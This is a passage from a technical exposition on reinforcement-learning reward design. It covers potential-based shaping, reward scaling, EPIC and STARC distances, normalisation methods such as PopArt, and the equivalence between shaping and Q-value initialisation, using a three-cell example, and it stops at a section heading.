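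The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The shaping reward for the last step then takes away whatever potential the agent has collected during the episode. The potential must also be zero at the end of episodes that a time limit cuts short, where any state can be the last. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Ng, Harada and Russell had left the shaping reward undefined in goal states, since the agent takes no actions there. Grześ points out that this is not enough, because the goal's potential is also part of the reward for the step that reaches it.

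The same condition explains the trouble with constants. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, note that adding a constant is a special case of shaping. If Φ has the value k/(γ − 1) in every state, each step earns an extra

γΦ − Φ = (γ − 1) × k/(γ − 1) = k.

Adding 1 per step in the three-cell row is therefore the same as using a potential of −10 everywhere, including at the exits. This leaves a term of −10 × 0.9ᴺ at the end of each episode, which penalizes leaving less the longer the agent waits. If the exits have a potential of zero instead, the step into an exit earns an extra 10 rather than an extra 1. From s0, the right exit is then worth 10.81, the left exit 10.2 and wandering forever 10. Each return is 10 higher than under the original reward, so their order is the same.

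### Potentials that change during learning

A designer may want to revise the potential while the agent learns, for instance because a program that estimates good potentials is improving. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this keeps every optimal policy if the extra reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrives there. For a step that leaves s, where the agent arrived at time t, and reaches s′ at time t′, the extra reward is γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t). The potential added when the agent arrives in a state is then the same one subtracted when it leaves, so the terms cancel as before. The potentials never have to converge, provided they stay bounded and episodes end with a potential of zero.

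The cancellation is easy to break in practice because many learning programs store past steps and train on them again later. Bahrpeyma points out that the terms no longer match if such a program updates the potential of s′ in a stored step but keeps the old potential of s. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a fixed potential has the same effect on a learner as a particular choice of initial values, but no choice of initial values has the same effect as a changing potential.

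### Redistributing reward over successor states

When a reward R(s, a, s′) depends on where an action leads, a designer can raise it for one successor state and lower it for another. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution if the average reward, weighted by the transition probabilities, stays the same for every state and action. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability and earns 0 either way. A reward of 100 for reaching A and −100 for reaching B has the same average. Since Q-values depend on the reward only through these averages, redistribution doesn't change any Q-value. The reverse also holds, so someone who knows all the Q-values of a policy can work out the reward, but only up to redistribution.

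Impossible transitions have probability zero, so their rewards can take any value. In the three-cell row, where moves never fail, these are the only rewards that redistribution can change. A designer could set the reward for jumping straight from s0 to s2 to a million without changing which policies are optimal.

Shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, but redistribution is guaranteed to preserve them only for one set of transition probabilities. If the chance of reaching A rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the action still earns 0 on average under the first reward, but it earns 20 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that this difference can be arbitrarily large. For any average rewards we choose for the states and actions whose transition probabilities differ between two environments, some redistribution that is harmless in the first environment produces those averages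 in the second.

This matters to anyone who infers a reward in a simulator and uses it in the real world, where the transition probabilities differ slightly. If the data cannot rule out redistribution, they do not constrain the reward at all wherever those probabilities differ. This problem does not arise if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, because such a reward equals its average over next states.

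### All the changes that keep the optimal policies of one environment

For a fixed environment and discount factor, Skalse and colleagues describe every change that keeps the set of optimal policies. A reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

Σₛ′ T(s′|s, a) [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others.

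Ψ is a candidate for the optimal value function under the new reward. The left-hand side is the value action a would have if Ψ were correct. The condition requires this value to equal Ψ(s) for every action that used to be optimal, and to be less than Ψ(s) for every other action. Ψ then solves the Bellman optimality equation for R₂. That equation has only one solution, so Ψ is the optimal value function under R₂, and the same actions are optimal as before.

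A designer can also use the condition to construct a reward, by picking any value for each state and any positive shortfall for each action that should not be optimal, then setting the rewards to match. In the three-cell row, the shortfalls for moving left are 0.61, 0.171 and 0.19. Scaling multiplies all three by the same factor, and shaping changes the cells' values but not the shortfalls. The full class allows any three positive shortfalls and any three values.

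The agent can make six moves in this row, so the reward consists of six numbers. Scaling and shaping together give the designer four numbers to choose, one factor and three potentials. The full class gives six, so the designer can change every reward slightly and independently without changing the optimal policy. Most rewards that share this optimal policy are therefore not rescaled or shaped versions of one another.

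The extra freedom is safe only for an agent that finds an exactly optimal policy. If the reward for the left exit rises from 0.2 to 0.809, moving right from s0 is still optimal, because it is worth 0.81. But an agent that goes left now loses only 0.001 under the changed reward, and 0.61 under the original. Skalse and colleagues point out that learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just the optimal ones.

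Some methods deliberately use this wider class. Designers often add a curiosity bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and such bonuses are not usually potential-based. Bahrpeyma describes ADOPS, a 2025 method that corrects the bonus during training. It uses the agent's value estimates to keep each action that looks suboptimal under the original reward ranked below the ones that look best. On the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration, ADOPS kept the benefit of the bonus, while earlier potential-based corrections did no better than no bonus. The guarantee for ADOPS is weaker than the one for potentials because it assumes that training ends in a stable policy.

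### EPIC: comparing rewards across environments

Scaling and shaping change a reward's numbers but not its optimal policies, so comparing two rewards number by number is misleading. Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance, used above to compare Eureka's rewards with a reference reward, removes both effects before the comparison.

The first step replaces R by a standard version C(R), which is the same for all shaped versions of R:

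C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The expectation runs over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently from distributions that the user fixes in advance. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. Raising the potential of s′ raises R(s, a, s′) and lowers the average of γR(s′, A, S′) by the same amount, and the formula adds these, so they also cancel. The last term removes any effect of the average potential.

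The second step is to draw many transitions from a distribution, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution, and compute the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling are at distance 0, while opposite rewards are at distance 1.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the harm from optimising the wrong reward. If an agent follows the optimal policy for R_B instead of the one for R_A, it loses at most

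16K‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

by R_A, where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of R_A. The factor K is large if the coverage distribution rarely includes the transitions that the two optimal policies make. The distance itself does not use the transition probabilities, so the bound applies even to environments that nobody has tried, as long as K is finite there.

They tested this in a simulated maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. A reward learned from numerical labels was at a distance of 0.036 from the true reward, and one learned from comparisons between paths was at a distance of 0.069. Agents trained on these two rewards scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned by a method that imitates demonstrations were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on them scored −27 and −31. The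 two rewards closer to the true one also produced much better agents when the wall was in a different place.

The distance can miss a difference between two rewards if the transitions used to compute it seldom reach the places where the rewards differ. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one except near a "mirage", a place far from the agent and on the other side of the wall, where it gave more reward than at the goal. The distance was only 0.017 with transitions from an agent that moved at random, which seldom got that far, but an agent trained on this reward scored −30. Mixing in transitions from an expert raised the distance to 0.40.

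Broad coverage also has a drawback, because EPIC draws states independently and so evaluates rewards on transitions that can never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward's values on these transitions are unreliable, since its training data contains none of them. It proposes DARD, which uses the transition probabilities to average over steps that can follow one another.

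### STARC: comparing rewards within one environment

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances for a given environment. Their starting point is a theorem about the order of all policies by expected return. Two rewards give the same order exactly when they differ by positive scaling, shaping and redistribution. A STARC distance removes all three, in three steps:

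1. Standardise each reward so that shaping and redistribution no longer affect it. One way is to fix any policy π, compute its values V^π under that reward, and replace R(s, a, s′) by the average of R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′) over the successor states S′.
2. Divide the result by its overall size, which removes scale. If the result is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two results.

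If π is the policy of always moving right in the three-cell row, the first step turns the original reward into 0 for each move to the right and −0.61, −0.171 and −0.19 for the moves to the left, the same values that shaping with Φ = V* produced. Changing the left exit's reward from 0.2 to −0.1 turns −0.61 into −0.91 and doesn't change the other values. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves the distance between rewards so that its largest possible value is 1, and on that scale these two rewards are about 0.06 apart. The distance is not zero, even though the optimal policy is the same, because the ranking of suboptimal policies differs. Leaving by the left exit is better than wandering forever under the first reward and worse under the second.

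STARC distances bound the worst-case loss from above and below. Suppose the designer switches from one policy to another that R₂ ranks at least as high. The switch can lower performance under R₁ by at most a constant times the distance, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies under R₁. Skalse and colleagues call a distance with this property sound. They call it complete if, for some such pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the distance. STARC distances are both sound and complete, so a small distance is sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case loss. Any two distances that are sound and complete in the same environment agree up to constant factors.

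EPIC is not sound in this sense. Its bound grows with the size of the reward rather than with the gap between the best and the worst policy. A reward that consists almost entirely of shaping can be very large even though all policies earn nearly the same, and then the bound allows a loss as big as the whole gap. EPIC also cannot be complete across all environments. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance could be, because in an environment where actions have no effect, optimising the wrong reward does not reduce performance.

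Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. They measured how closely each distance tracked the loss from optimising one reward instead of the other. The correlation was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

Estimates from samples can be much less accurate. In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous states, a shaped copy of the true reward should have been at distance 0 from it, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with the shaped copy closest and the negated reward furthest away.

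### What a distance of zero does not promise

If the distance between two rewards is zero, any policy that is optimal for one is also optimal for the other, though for EPIC this requires adequate coverage. Neither distance depends on the agent, so a distance of zero does not guarantee that a bounded agent will find an optimal policy under both rewards, take equally long to find it, or make the same mistakes along the way.

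In the three-cell row, the original reward and its shaped version with Φ = V* are at STARC distance 0. Yet a one-step planner leaves by the left exit under the original reward, earning 0.2 by the designer reward, and walks to the right exit under the shaped version, earning 1. A large distance doesn't reliably indicate different behaviour for this planner either. Lowering the right exit's reward from 1 to 0.1 gives a reward at distance 0.95 from the original, close to the maximum, but the two are behaviour-equivalent for this planner.

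Rewards with a STARC distance of zero can also affect learning differently. If one reward gives 0 for an action and the other gives 100 or −100 with equal probability, the distance between them is zero, but a Q-learner that receives the second has to average out the noise before it can estimate the action's value. With neural networks, even a change that cancels exactly in theory can affect learning. Bahrpeyma cites 2025 experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding the same number to every potential measurably changed how well shaping worked.

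## Multiplying a reward by a constant

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as shown above. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) restricts this claim to un-regularised Q-learning, which excludes agents that also earn a bonus for acting at random. There are other exceptions among bounded agents. Multiplying by c can change what an agent does whenever the agent combines its rewards or values with a number that the designer has not also multiplied by c, such as an initial value, a temperature or a cap.

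### Tables of values

A greedy or ε-greedy Q-learner that starts from zero values acts identically under R and cR. Suppose that at some point every entry in its table is c times what it would have been under R. The next update gives

(1 − α)cQ(s, a) + α[cr + γ maxₐ′ cQ(s′, a′)],

which is again c times the entry under R. At the start all entries are zero, so the condition holds then and at every later step. The ranking of the actions never changes, and with the same random draws the agent makes the same moves.

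With other initial values, the condition fails at the start. Dividing the whole table by c shows that a learner with reward cR and initial values Q₀ acts like one with reward R and initial values Q₀/c. Multiplying the reward by 10 therefore has the same effect on the learner's actions as dividing the initial values by 10.

Multiplying the reward by a constant can change which exit a learner settles on in the three-cell row. Suppose a greedy learner has a learning rate of 0.1 and initial values of 0.5. The left exit gives only 0.2, so each visit lowers its estimate, and the learner takes that exit at most four times before settling on the right one. If the designer multiplies the reward by 10, the left exit gives 2, and the first visit raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.65. The estimate for moving right from s0 is lower than that, so the learner leaves by the left exit in every later episode.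 It then earns 0.2 per episode by the designer reward, not 1. Raising the initial values to 5 restores the original behaviour.

### Scale and temperature

A softmax agent divides each value by a temperature τ, so only the ratio of value to temperature affects its choices. Multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing τ by c, so the agent acts as before only if the designer also multiplies τ by c. An observer therefore cannot distinguish an agent with reward R and temperature τ from one with reward cR and temperature cτ.

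At s0, the optimal value of moving right is 0.61 higher than that of the other move, so a softmax agent that uses the optimal values at temperature 1 moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.61) = 0.648. Multiplying the reward by 10 widens the gap to 6.1 and raises the probability to 0.998. Multiplying it by 0.1 instead lowers the probability to 0.515, hardly better than chance.

A large factor helps here because the values are already correct, but it can slow down an agent that is still learning them. If a softmax Q-learner starts with all values at zero and happens to leave by the left exit first, its estimate for that exit becomes 0.02c. In the next episode, it moves right from s0 49.5% of the time with c = 1 but only 12% of the time with c = 100, so with the larger factor it may take much longer to discover the better exit.

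At each step, an entropy-regularised agent's goal counts its reward plus τ times the entropy of its action probabilities, a measure of how random the choice is. Multiplying both the reward and τ by c multiplies the whole goal by c, so the best policy stays the same. Multiplying the reward alone changes which policy is best. At τ = 1, an even choice between two moves gives a bonus of about 0.69, and the bonuses from wandering forever can add up to a discounted total of about 6.9, far more than the reward of 1 at the right exit. Solving the Bellman equation with this bonus gives a policy that takes the right exit from s2 only 7% of the time. With the reward multiplied by 10 and τ still at 1, the policy takes that exit 83% of the time.

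### Step sizes and gradient clipping

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps. The size of each step depends on the error, which is the difference between the network's estimate and the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). Multiplying the rewards by c also multiplies the targets and the typical errors by c.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) showed that the steps do not always grow in proportion to the rewards. The last layer of the network multiplies internal features by weights to produce a value. When the rewards are multiplied by c, these weights need to grow by a factor of c, and their updates do too. In the lower layers, an update is proportional to both the error and the last layer's weights. Each of these grows by a factor of c, so the update grows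 by c². Doubling the rewards therefore quadruples the lower layers' updates, although the features need not change. A learning rate that works at one reward scale may therefore not work at another. When van Hasselt and colleagues trained a deep Q-learner on 57 Atari video games with the games' own scores as rewards, typical gradient sizes ranged over more than six orders of magnitude.

Many programs limit this with gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a fixed threshold. Clipping never applies when c is small, but when c is large it applies to almost every update, so a large error moves the weights no further than a moderate one.

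The optimiser Adam removes much of the dependence on scale, because it divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the usual size of that weight's gradients. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues found in *Return-based Scaling* (2021) that Adam made updates of about the same size for all large losses but smaller ones for losses below about 1. The small constant that prevents division by zero in Adam's formula sets this threshold. With plain gradient descent, their Atari agent scored about as well as random play at every learning rate they tried.

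Even with Adam, the estimates have further to move when the correct values are c times larger. A network's outputs usually start near zero, so steps of a fixed size take longer to reach the larger values. The Atari game Skiing gives large negative rewards at every step, and in Schaul and colleagues' runs it could take 500 million frames of play before the average value estimate was accurate. Starting the network's output at the average return removed this delay.

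### Caps on rewards and values

DQN, the first deep Q-learner to play many Atari games, used reward clipping, which replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1. Scaling rewards before clipping can change even the optimal policy. In the three-cell row, clipping leaves the original rewards of 0.2 and 1 unchanged. If the designer multiplies them by 10, both exits give 1 after clipping. From s0, the left exit is then worth 1 and the right exit 0.81, so a perfect optimiser goes left. Any factor above 4.05 has this effect.

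Most rewards in Atari games are larger than 1, so clipped rewards mainly measure how often an agent scores. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that in Ms. Pac-Man a pellet gives 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but clipping reduces both to 1. Dividing the rewards by 1,600, the most a single ghost can give, before clipping would preserve the difference, though a pellet would then be worth less than 0.02. Schaul and colleagues say that clipping makes some games impossible to solve, including Bowling and Skiing. Clipping still gave the highest average score of the scaling methods they tried on an agent with a single value estimate, because in many Atari games scoring often is a good way to score highly.

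Some networks limit values instead of rewards. For each action, C51 (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) outputs the probabilities of 51 possible returns spaced evenly from −10 to 10, and it counts returns above 10 as 10. In the three-cell row, the right exit can therefore be worth at most 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 from s0. The left exit is worth more than that for any factor above 40.5, so the agent prefers it. A very small factor causes a different difficulty, because the network has to express the difference between the two moves through small differences in probability. With c = 0.1, for example, every value in the row lies between the neighbouring returns 0 and 0.4.

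### The exploration constant in tree search

Monte Carlo tree search plans by simulating many possible futures from the current state. A common rule, UCT, gives the next simulation to the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + C√(ln N / n),

where Q(s, a) is the average return of the action's simulations so far, n is their number, N is the number for all actions together, and C is the exploration constant. The second term favours actions that the search has seldom tried. It does not grow with the reward, so multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on the search as dividing C by c.

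Suppose that each simulation from s0 returns exactly the optimal value of its first move, and that C = 1. About 7 of the first 100 simulations then start by moving left. Multiplying the reward by 0.1 raises this to about 40, and multiplying it by 10 lowers it to one. One is enough here because the returns are exact, but when returns are noisy, a large factor can make the search abandon the best action after a single unlucky simulation. MuZero, a planning agent that DeepMind published in 2020, avoids this by rescaling the values in each search tree to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values found so far.

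### Normalising targets and errors

A designer who does not know the right scale in advance can let the agent estimate it. Van Hasselt and colleagues' method, PopArt, keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets. The network learns a normalised value wh + b, where h is the vector of features, w is the last layer's weights and b is a constant. The agent uses σ(wh + b) + μ as its value estimate.

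Changing μ and σ alone would change every estimate. When PopArt updates them to μ′ and σ′, it therefore also replaces w with (σ/σ′)w and b with (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′, which leaves the estimates unchanged. If the designer multiplies the reward by c, σ soon grows by a factor of c, and the lower layers receive about the same updates as before. But the value estimates still grow by a factor of c, so a softmax agent that acts on them still needs a higher temperature.

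On the 57 Atari games, PopArt reduced the range of typical gradient sizes to less than two orders of magnitude, compared with almost four for reward clipping. It scored at least as well as clipping on 32 games. The median difference was only 0.4 percentage points on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human performance, but scores on individual games changed a lot. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the valuable mothership quickly and scored lower than the clipped agent, which shot at everything. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute such losses partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made the agents look only a dozen or so seconds ahead.

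*Observe and Look Further* (2018) reports that PopArt did much worse than the paper's own method in an Atari agent that also learned from demonstrations. The paper suggests this happened because the demonstrations contained large rewards from the beginning, before the running estimates had adjusted. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extended PopArt to agents that learn a policy as well as values, and found that a single pair of estimates was not enough for an agent that learns many tasks at once.

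Schaul and colleagues' return-based scaling is simpler. It divides each error by σ, where

σ² = Var[R] + Var[γ] E[G²].

G is the return from each step onwards. The discount γ varies because it counts as zero on the last step of an episode. On the direct route to the right exit in the three-cell row, the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, the discounts are 0.9, 0.9 and 0, and the returns are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. These values give σ ≈ 0.61. Multiplying the rewards by 10 gives σ ≈ 6.1, so the scaled errors stay the same size.

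In runs of a billion frames on the same 57 games, return-based scaling made no meaningful difference to an agent with one value estimate, probably because Adam had already adjusted for the scale. It greatly improved an agent whose network learned ten value estimates at once, for five discount factors and for clipped and unclipped rewards. Without scaling, the estimates with the largest errors dominated the training of the shared network. Return-based scaling also worked better than PopArt on Asterix, where the score counter returns to zero at a million points and the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's performance repeatedly collapsed as it adapted to each of these rewards, while return-based scaling, which averages over all past data, stayed stable. These results come from one run per game.

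Recent systems combine several of these ideas. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, predicts values using exponentially spaced outputs, which cover both very small and very large returns. To train its policy, it divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, or by 1 if the gap is smaller than that. Multiplying the reward by c therefore makes no difference to the scaled returns while the gap stays above 1, but still matters when the gap is smaller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still treats reward scaling as a separate source of failures and describes PopArt as a way to avoid clipping. Some methods for training language models normalise rewards within each group of answers.

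Rescaling does not always help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained an agent to adjust a genetic algorithm while it searched for a string of n ones. The best version added a constant chosen to suit the problem to the reward. Dividing the original reward by n as well made the algorithm slightly slower on average, with about the same performance at n = 50, 100 and 200 but worse performance on larger problems.

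Comparing only two scales can miss a failure at a scale between them. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tests four versions of a learner at seven reward scales, with 12 runs of each combination in each of three environments, or 1,008 runs in all. It calls a scale usable if the typical score near the end of training reaches a threshold, such as 0.8, and measures the width of the range of usable scales. If the learner fails at a scale inside that range, the range splits in two.

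Normalisation also weakens the guarantee about optimal policies, because its factor changes during training. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation among the features of deep reinforcement learning that can undermine such guarantees. Suppose a program multiplies rewards by 10 while it has found only the left exit, and by 2 after it finds the right one. If it stores the scaled rewards and trains on both, the left exit is worth 2 from s0 and the right exit 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. The agent then prefers the left exit, although it would prefer the right exit if either factor were used throughout.

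### A reward signal with limited range and resolution

In all these cases, a designer could in principle multiply the other numbers by c too. This may be impossible in an animal, because its brain can produce only a limited range of reward. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2007) studied what reward evolution would select for such an agent. This is an optimal reward problem in which the agent reward is happiness and the designer reward is some output that helps reproduction, such as food.

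The agent makes a choice, and chance then raises or lowers the resulting output y. The agent prefers choices with higher expected happiness, E[V(y)], but two constraints limit how well it can compare them. Happiness must lie between 0 and 1, and the agent cannot rank two choices whose expected happiness differs by no more than a small threshold ε. It picks at random among the choices it cannot distinguish from the best one. Evolution selects the function V that makes this set as small as possible.

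If happiness had no limits, multiplying it by a large constant would solve the problem. Rayo and Becker (2005), a draft of the same paper, considers V(y) = cy. The agent then overlooks losses of expected output only up to ε/c, which can be made arbitrarily small by increasing c. Multiplying happiness by c is equivalent to dividing ε by c, just as multiplying a softmax agent's reward by c is equivalent to dividing its temperature by c.

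With the limits in place, V can be steep only over a narrow range of outputs. Rayo and Becker proved that the best V is a step, with happiness 0 below some output ŷ and 1 from ŷ upwards. To separate the best choice from a slightly worse one, V should be 1 for outputs that are more likely under the best choice and 0 for the rest. In their model, the probability curves for the two choices cross once, so the step belongs at the crossing. As ε shrinks, ŷ approaches the expected output of the best choice.

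A numerical example shows how much rescaling can reduce performance. Suppose expected output ranges from 0 for the worst choice to 1 for the best, actual output includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 0.02. The original happiness function rises linearly from 0 at y = −2 to 1 at y = 4. The table shows what happens when this function is multiplied by a factor and capped at 1.

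| Happiness function | Largest loss of expected output the agent overlooks |
|---|---|
| Straight line × 0.1 | 1 (it cannot rank any choices) |
| Straight line | 0.12 |
| Straight line × 10, cut off at 1 | about 0.7 |
| Best step | 0.05 |

Multiplying the reward by 0.1 makes all the differences in happiness too small for the agent to notice. Multiplying it by 10 makes the agent almost equally happy with every likely output, because happiness reaches its maximum at y = −1.4. The step function does best because happiness rises from its minimum to its maximum where the choices differ most.

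The sharp step depends on the strong assumptions that happiness within the limits has no downside and that evolution knows as much as the agent about what output is achievable. Rayo and Becker obtain a smoother, S-shaped function if extreme happiness has a physical downside, and they say the slope should also spread out if the agent knows more than evolution does.

If opportunities improve, a fixed step stops being useful, because every choice leads to an output above it. The step has to change with what the agent can expect to achieve. In one of Rayo and Becker's examples, luck carries over fully from one period to the next, and the best step is the previous period's output. The agent is happy only when it does at least as well as last time, so a lasting improvement makes it happier only briefly.

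Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare setting the scale of a reward to setting the range of a voltmeter: if the range is too high the needle hardly moves, and if it is too low the needle hits the stop. They describe an agent that can tell only which interval an outcome falls in, and guesses when two outcomes fall in the same one. If outcomes are equally likely anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent with nine thresholds between intervals makes the fewest mistakes when the thresholds are evenly spaced, and it then chooses the worse of two outcomes 5% of the time. If all outcomes become ten times larger and the thresholds don't move, the error rate rises to 41%. If the outcomes instead shrink to a tenth, they all fall in the lowest interval and the agent is wrong half the time.

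Robson, Whitehead and Robalino object in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (2022) that Rayo and Becker give no mechanism for such rapid adjustment, and propose one for the agent with thresholds. Whenever an outcome falls between two thresholds, both move a small step towards each other. Robson and his colleagues prove that, as the steps become very small, the thresholds end up dividing the outcomes into equally likely intervals, whatever the distribution. After the outcomes shrink to a tenth of their previous size, the thresholds therefore move below 0.1 and the error rate returns to about 5%, but the agent makes more mistakes until then.

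## Adding a constant or a potential when the agent learns values

Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it can change which exit a learner ends up using. Suppose a greedy Q-learner in the three-cell row starts with a table of zeros and breaks ties at random. Under the original reward, its first exit on the left makes Q(s0, left) positive while Q(s0, right) is still zero, so it never moves right from s0 again. It avoids this only if its first three episodes all end at the right exit, which has a probability of 1 in 24.

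Under the reward shaped with Φ = V*, moving right earns 0 in every cell and moving left earns less than 0. Each move left makes the learned value of that move negative, while the learned values of moving right stay at zero. The learner therefore moves left at most three times in its lifetime. Measured by the designer reward, it soon earns 1 in every episode, whereas a learner given the original reward gets stuck at 0.2 in 23 of 24 lifetimes.

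### Shaping as a change of initial values

Wiewiora's theorem explains the difference. It compares two Q-learners with the same learning rate. The first receives the shaped reward r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and starts from initial values Q₀(s, a). The second receives only r, but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both go through the same experience, their tables always differ by exactly the potential:

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Φ(s).

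This holds at the start by construction. Suppose it still holds just before some update. Each learner moves its entry by α times an error, and the second learner's error is

r + γ maxₐ′ Q₂(s′, a′) − Q₂(s, a).

We can replace each Q₂ by Q₁ plus the potential. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, it comes out of the maximum, which leaves

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q₁(s′, a′) − Q₁(s, a).

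This equals the first learner's error, which includes the shaping reward. Both entries therefore change by the same amount, so the tables still differ by Φ(s) after this update and, by induction, after every later one.

The two tables therefore differ in each state only by a number that is the same for all actions. Any rule that depends only on differences between those actions' values gives both learners the same choice probabilities. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based, and they include the greedy, ε-greedy and softmax rules. Under these rules, the learners are equally likely to go through any given history, so their performance, as the designer measures it, is the same. The result also holds for Sarsa, which replaces the maximum in the update with the value of the action the agent takes next, and for versions of both algorithms that spread each error over recently visited states.

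In the three-cell row, shaping with V* thus has the same effect as starting the table at 0.81 in s0, 0.9 in s1 and 1 in s2. For a learner with a table, Wiewiora advises setting the initial values that way and not changing the reward.

### Where the equivalence fails

The proof assumes that terminal states have a value of zero in both tables, so the potential must be zero there. It also assumes that raising the values of all actions in a state by the same amount doesn't change how the agent chooses among them. This isn't true of an agent that picks actions in proportion to their values. Given two actions worth 1 and 2, it chooses the better one about 67% of the time, but only about 52% of the time if a potential raises both values by 10.

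No fixed choice of initial values has the same effect as a potential that changes during learning. Suppose the designer replaces Φ by Φ_new between two episodes. By the theorem, the unshaped learner would then have to add Φ_new(s) − Φ(s) to all its entries for each state s to keep matching the shaped one. A changing potential therefore acts like a series of changes to the table's values. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the guarantee about optimal policies to keep improving its potential throughout training, but that guarantee does not cover how these changes affect the learner along the way.

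The theorem is harder to apply to neural networks. In a table, the designer can raise the entries for one state without changing the others, but states in a network share weights. The proof still works if the second learner adds Φ(s) to its network's output as a fixed term, because both networks then have the same errors and gradients. The proof fails if the designer trains the weights until the output resembles Φ, because the two networks then start with different weights and generalise differently. Wiewiora left continuous state spaces for future work.

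Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, worked out the corresponding identity for PPO, which uses one network for the policy and another, the critic, to estimate how good each state is. If the critic's estimate is lower by Φ(s) under the shaped reward, the errors that train the policy are the same as without shaping. This is exact only if the potential is zero at terminal states, the program handles time limits correctly, and nothing rescales the reward. PPO programs often rescale it, including the one in their experiments. The critic must also be able to represent the difference, but their agent saw only a small patch of a maze, while the potential depended on its position in the whole maze.

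*A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) proves Wiewiora's result for agents whose rewards and potentials depend on a goal, but notes that the proof does not establish policy invariance for its method, MiRA, as implemented.

### A rule for reward, initial values and temperature together

Shaping and scaling combine into one rule. Suppose a softmax Q-learner has reward R, initial values Q₀ and temperature τ. Its behaviour stays exactly the same if the designer makes these three changes together, for any positive c and any potential Φ that is zero at the exits:

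| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | R | cR + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| Initial values | Q₀(s, a) | cQ₀(s, a) − Φ(s) |
| Temperature | τ | cτ |

To prove this, we show that each entry in the new table always equals cQ(s, a) − Φ(s), where Q(s, a) is the entry in the old one. It does at the start. The target for the next update is

cr + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ [cQ(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)] = c[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)] − Φ(s),

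because the two terms in Φ(s′) cancel. This is c times the old target, minus Φ(s). The updated entry is a weighted average of the previous entry and the target, so it has the same form.

The softmax rule then divides cQ(s, a) − Φ(s) by cτ, which gives Q(s, a)/τ − Φ(s)/(cτ). The second term is the same for every action in s, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Greedy and ε-greedy learners have no temperature, so they need only the first two changes.

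Changing the reward alone generally changes behaviour. The greedy learner above did much better with shaping because its table still started at zero. If the designer shapes the reward with V* and also starts the table at −V*, the learner again gets stuck at the left exit in 23 of 24 lifetimes.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant k to every reward is the same as shaping with Φ = −k/(1 − γ). Under the rule, learning stays the same if the designer also raises all initial values by k/(1 − γ), which is 100k when γ = 0.99. A designer who adds k without raising the initial values in effect lowers them by that amount. A positive constant therefore makes a learner pessimistic about actions it has not tried, and a negative constant makes it optimistic.

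### Fish-or-Bait: what a constant can do

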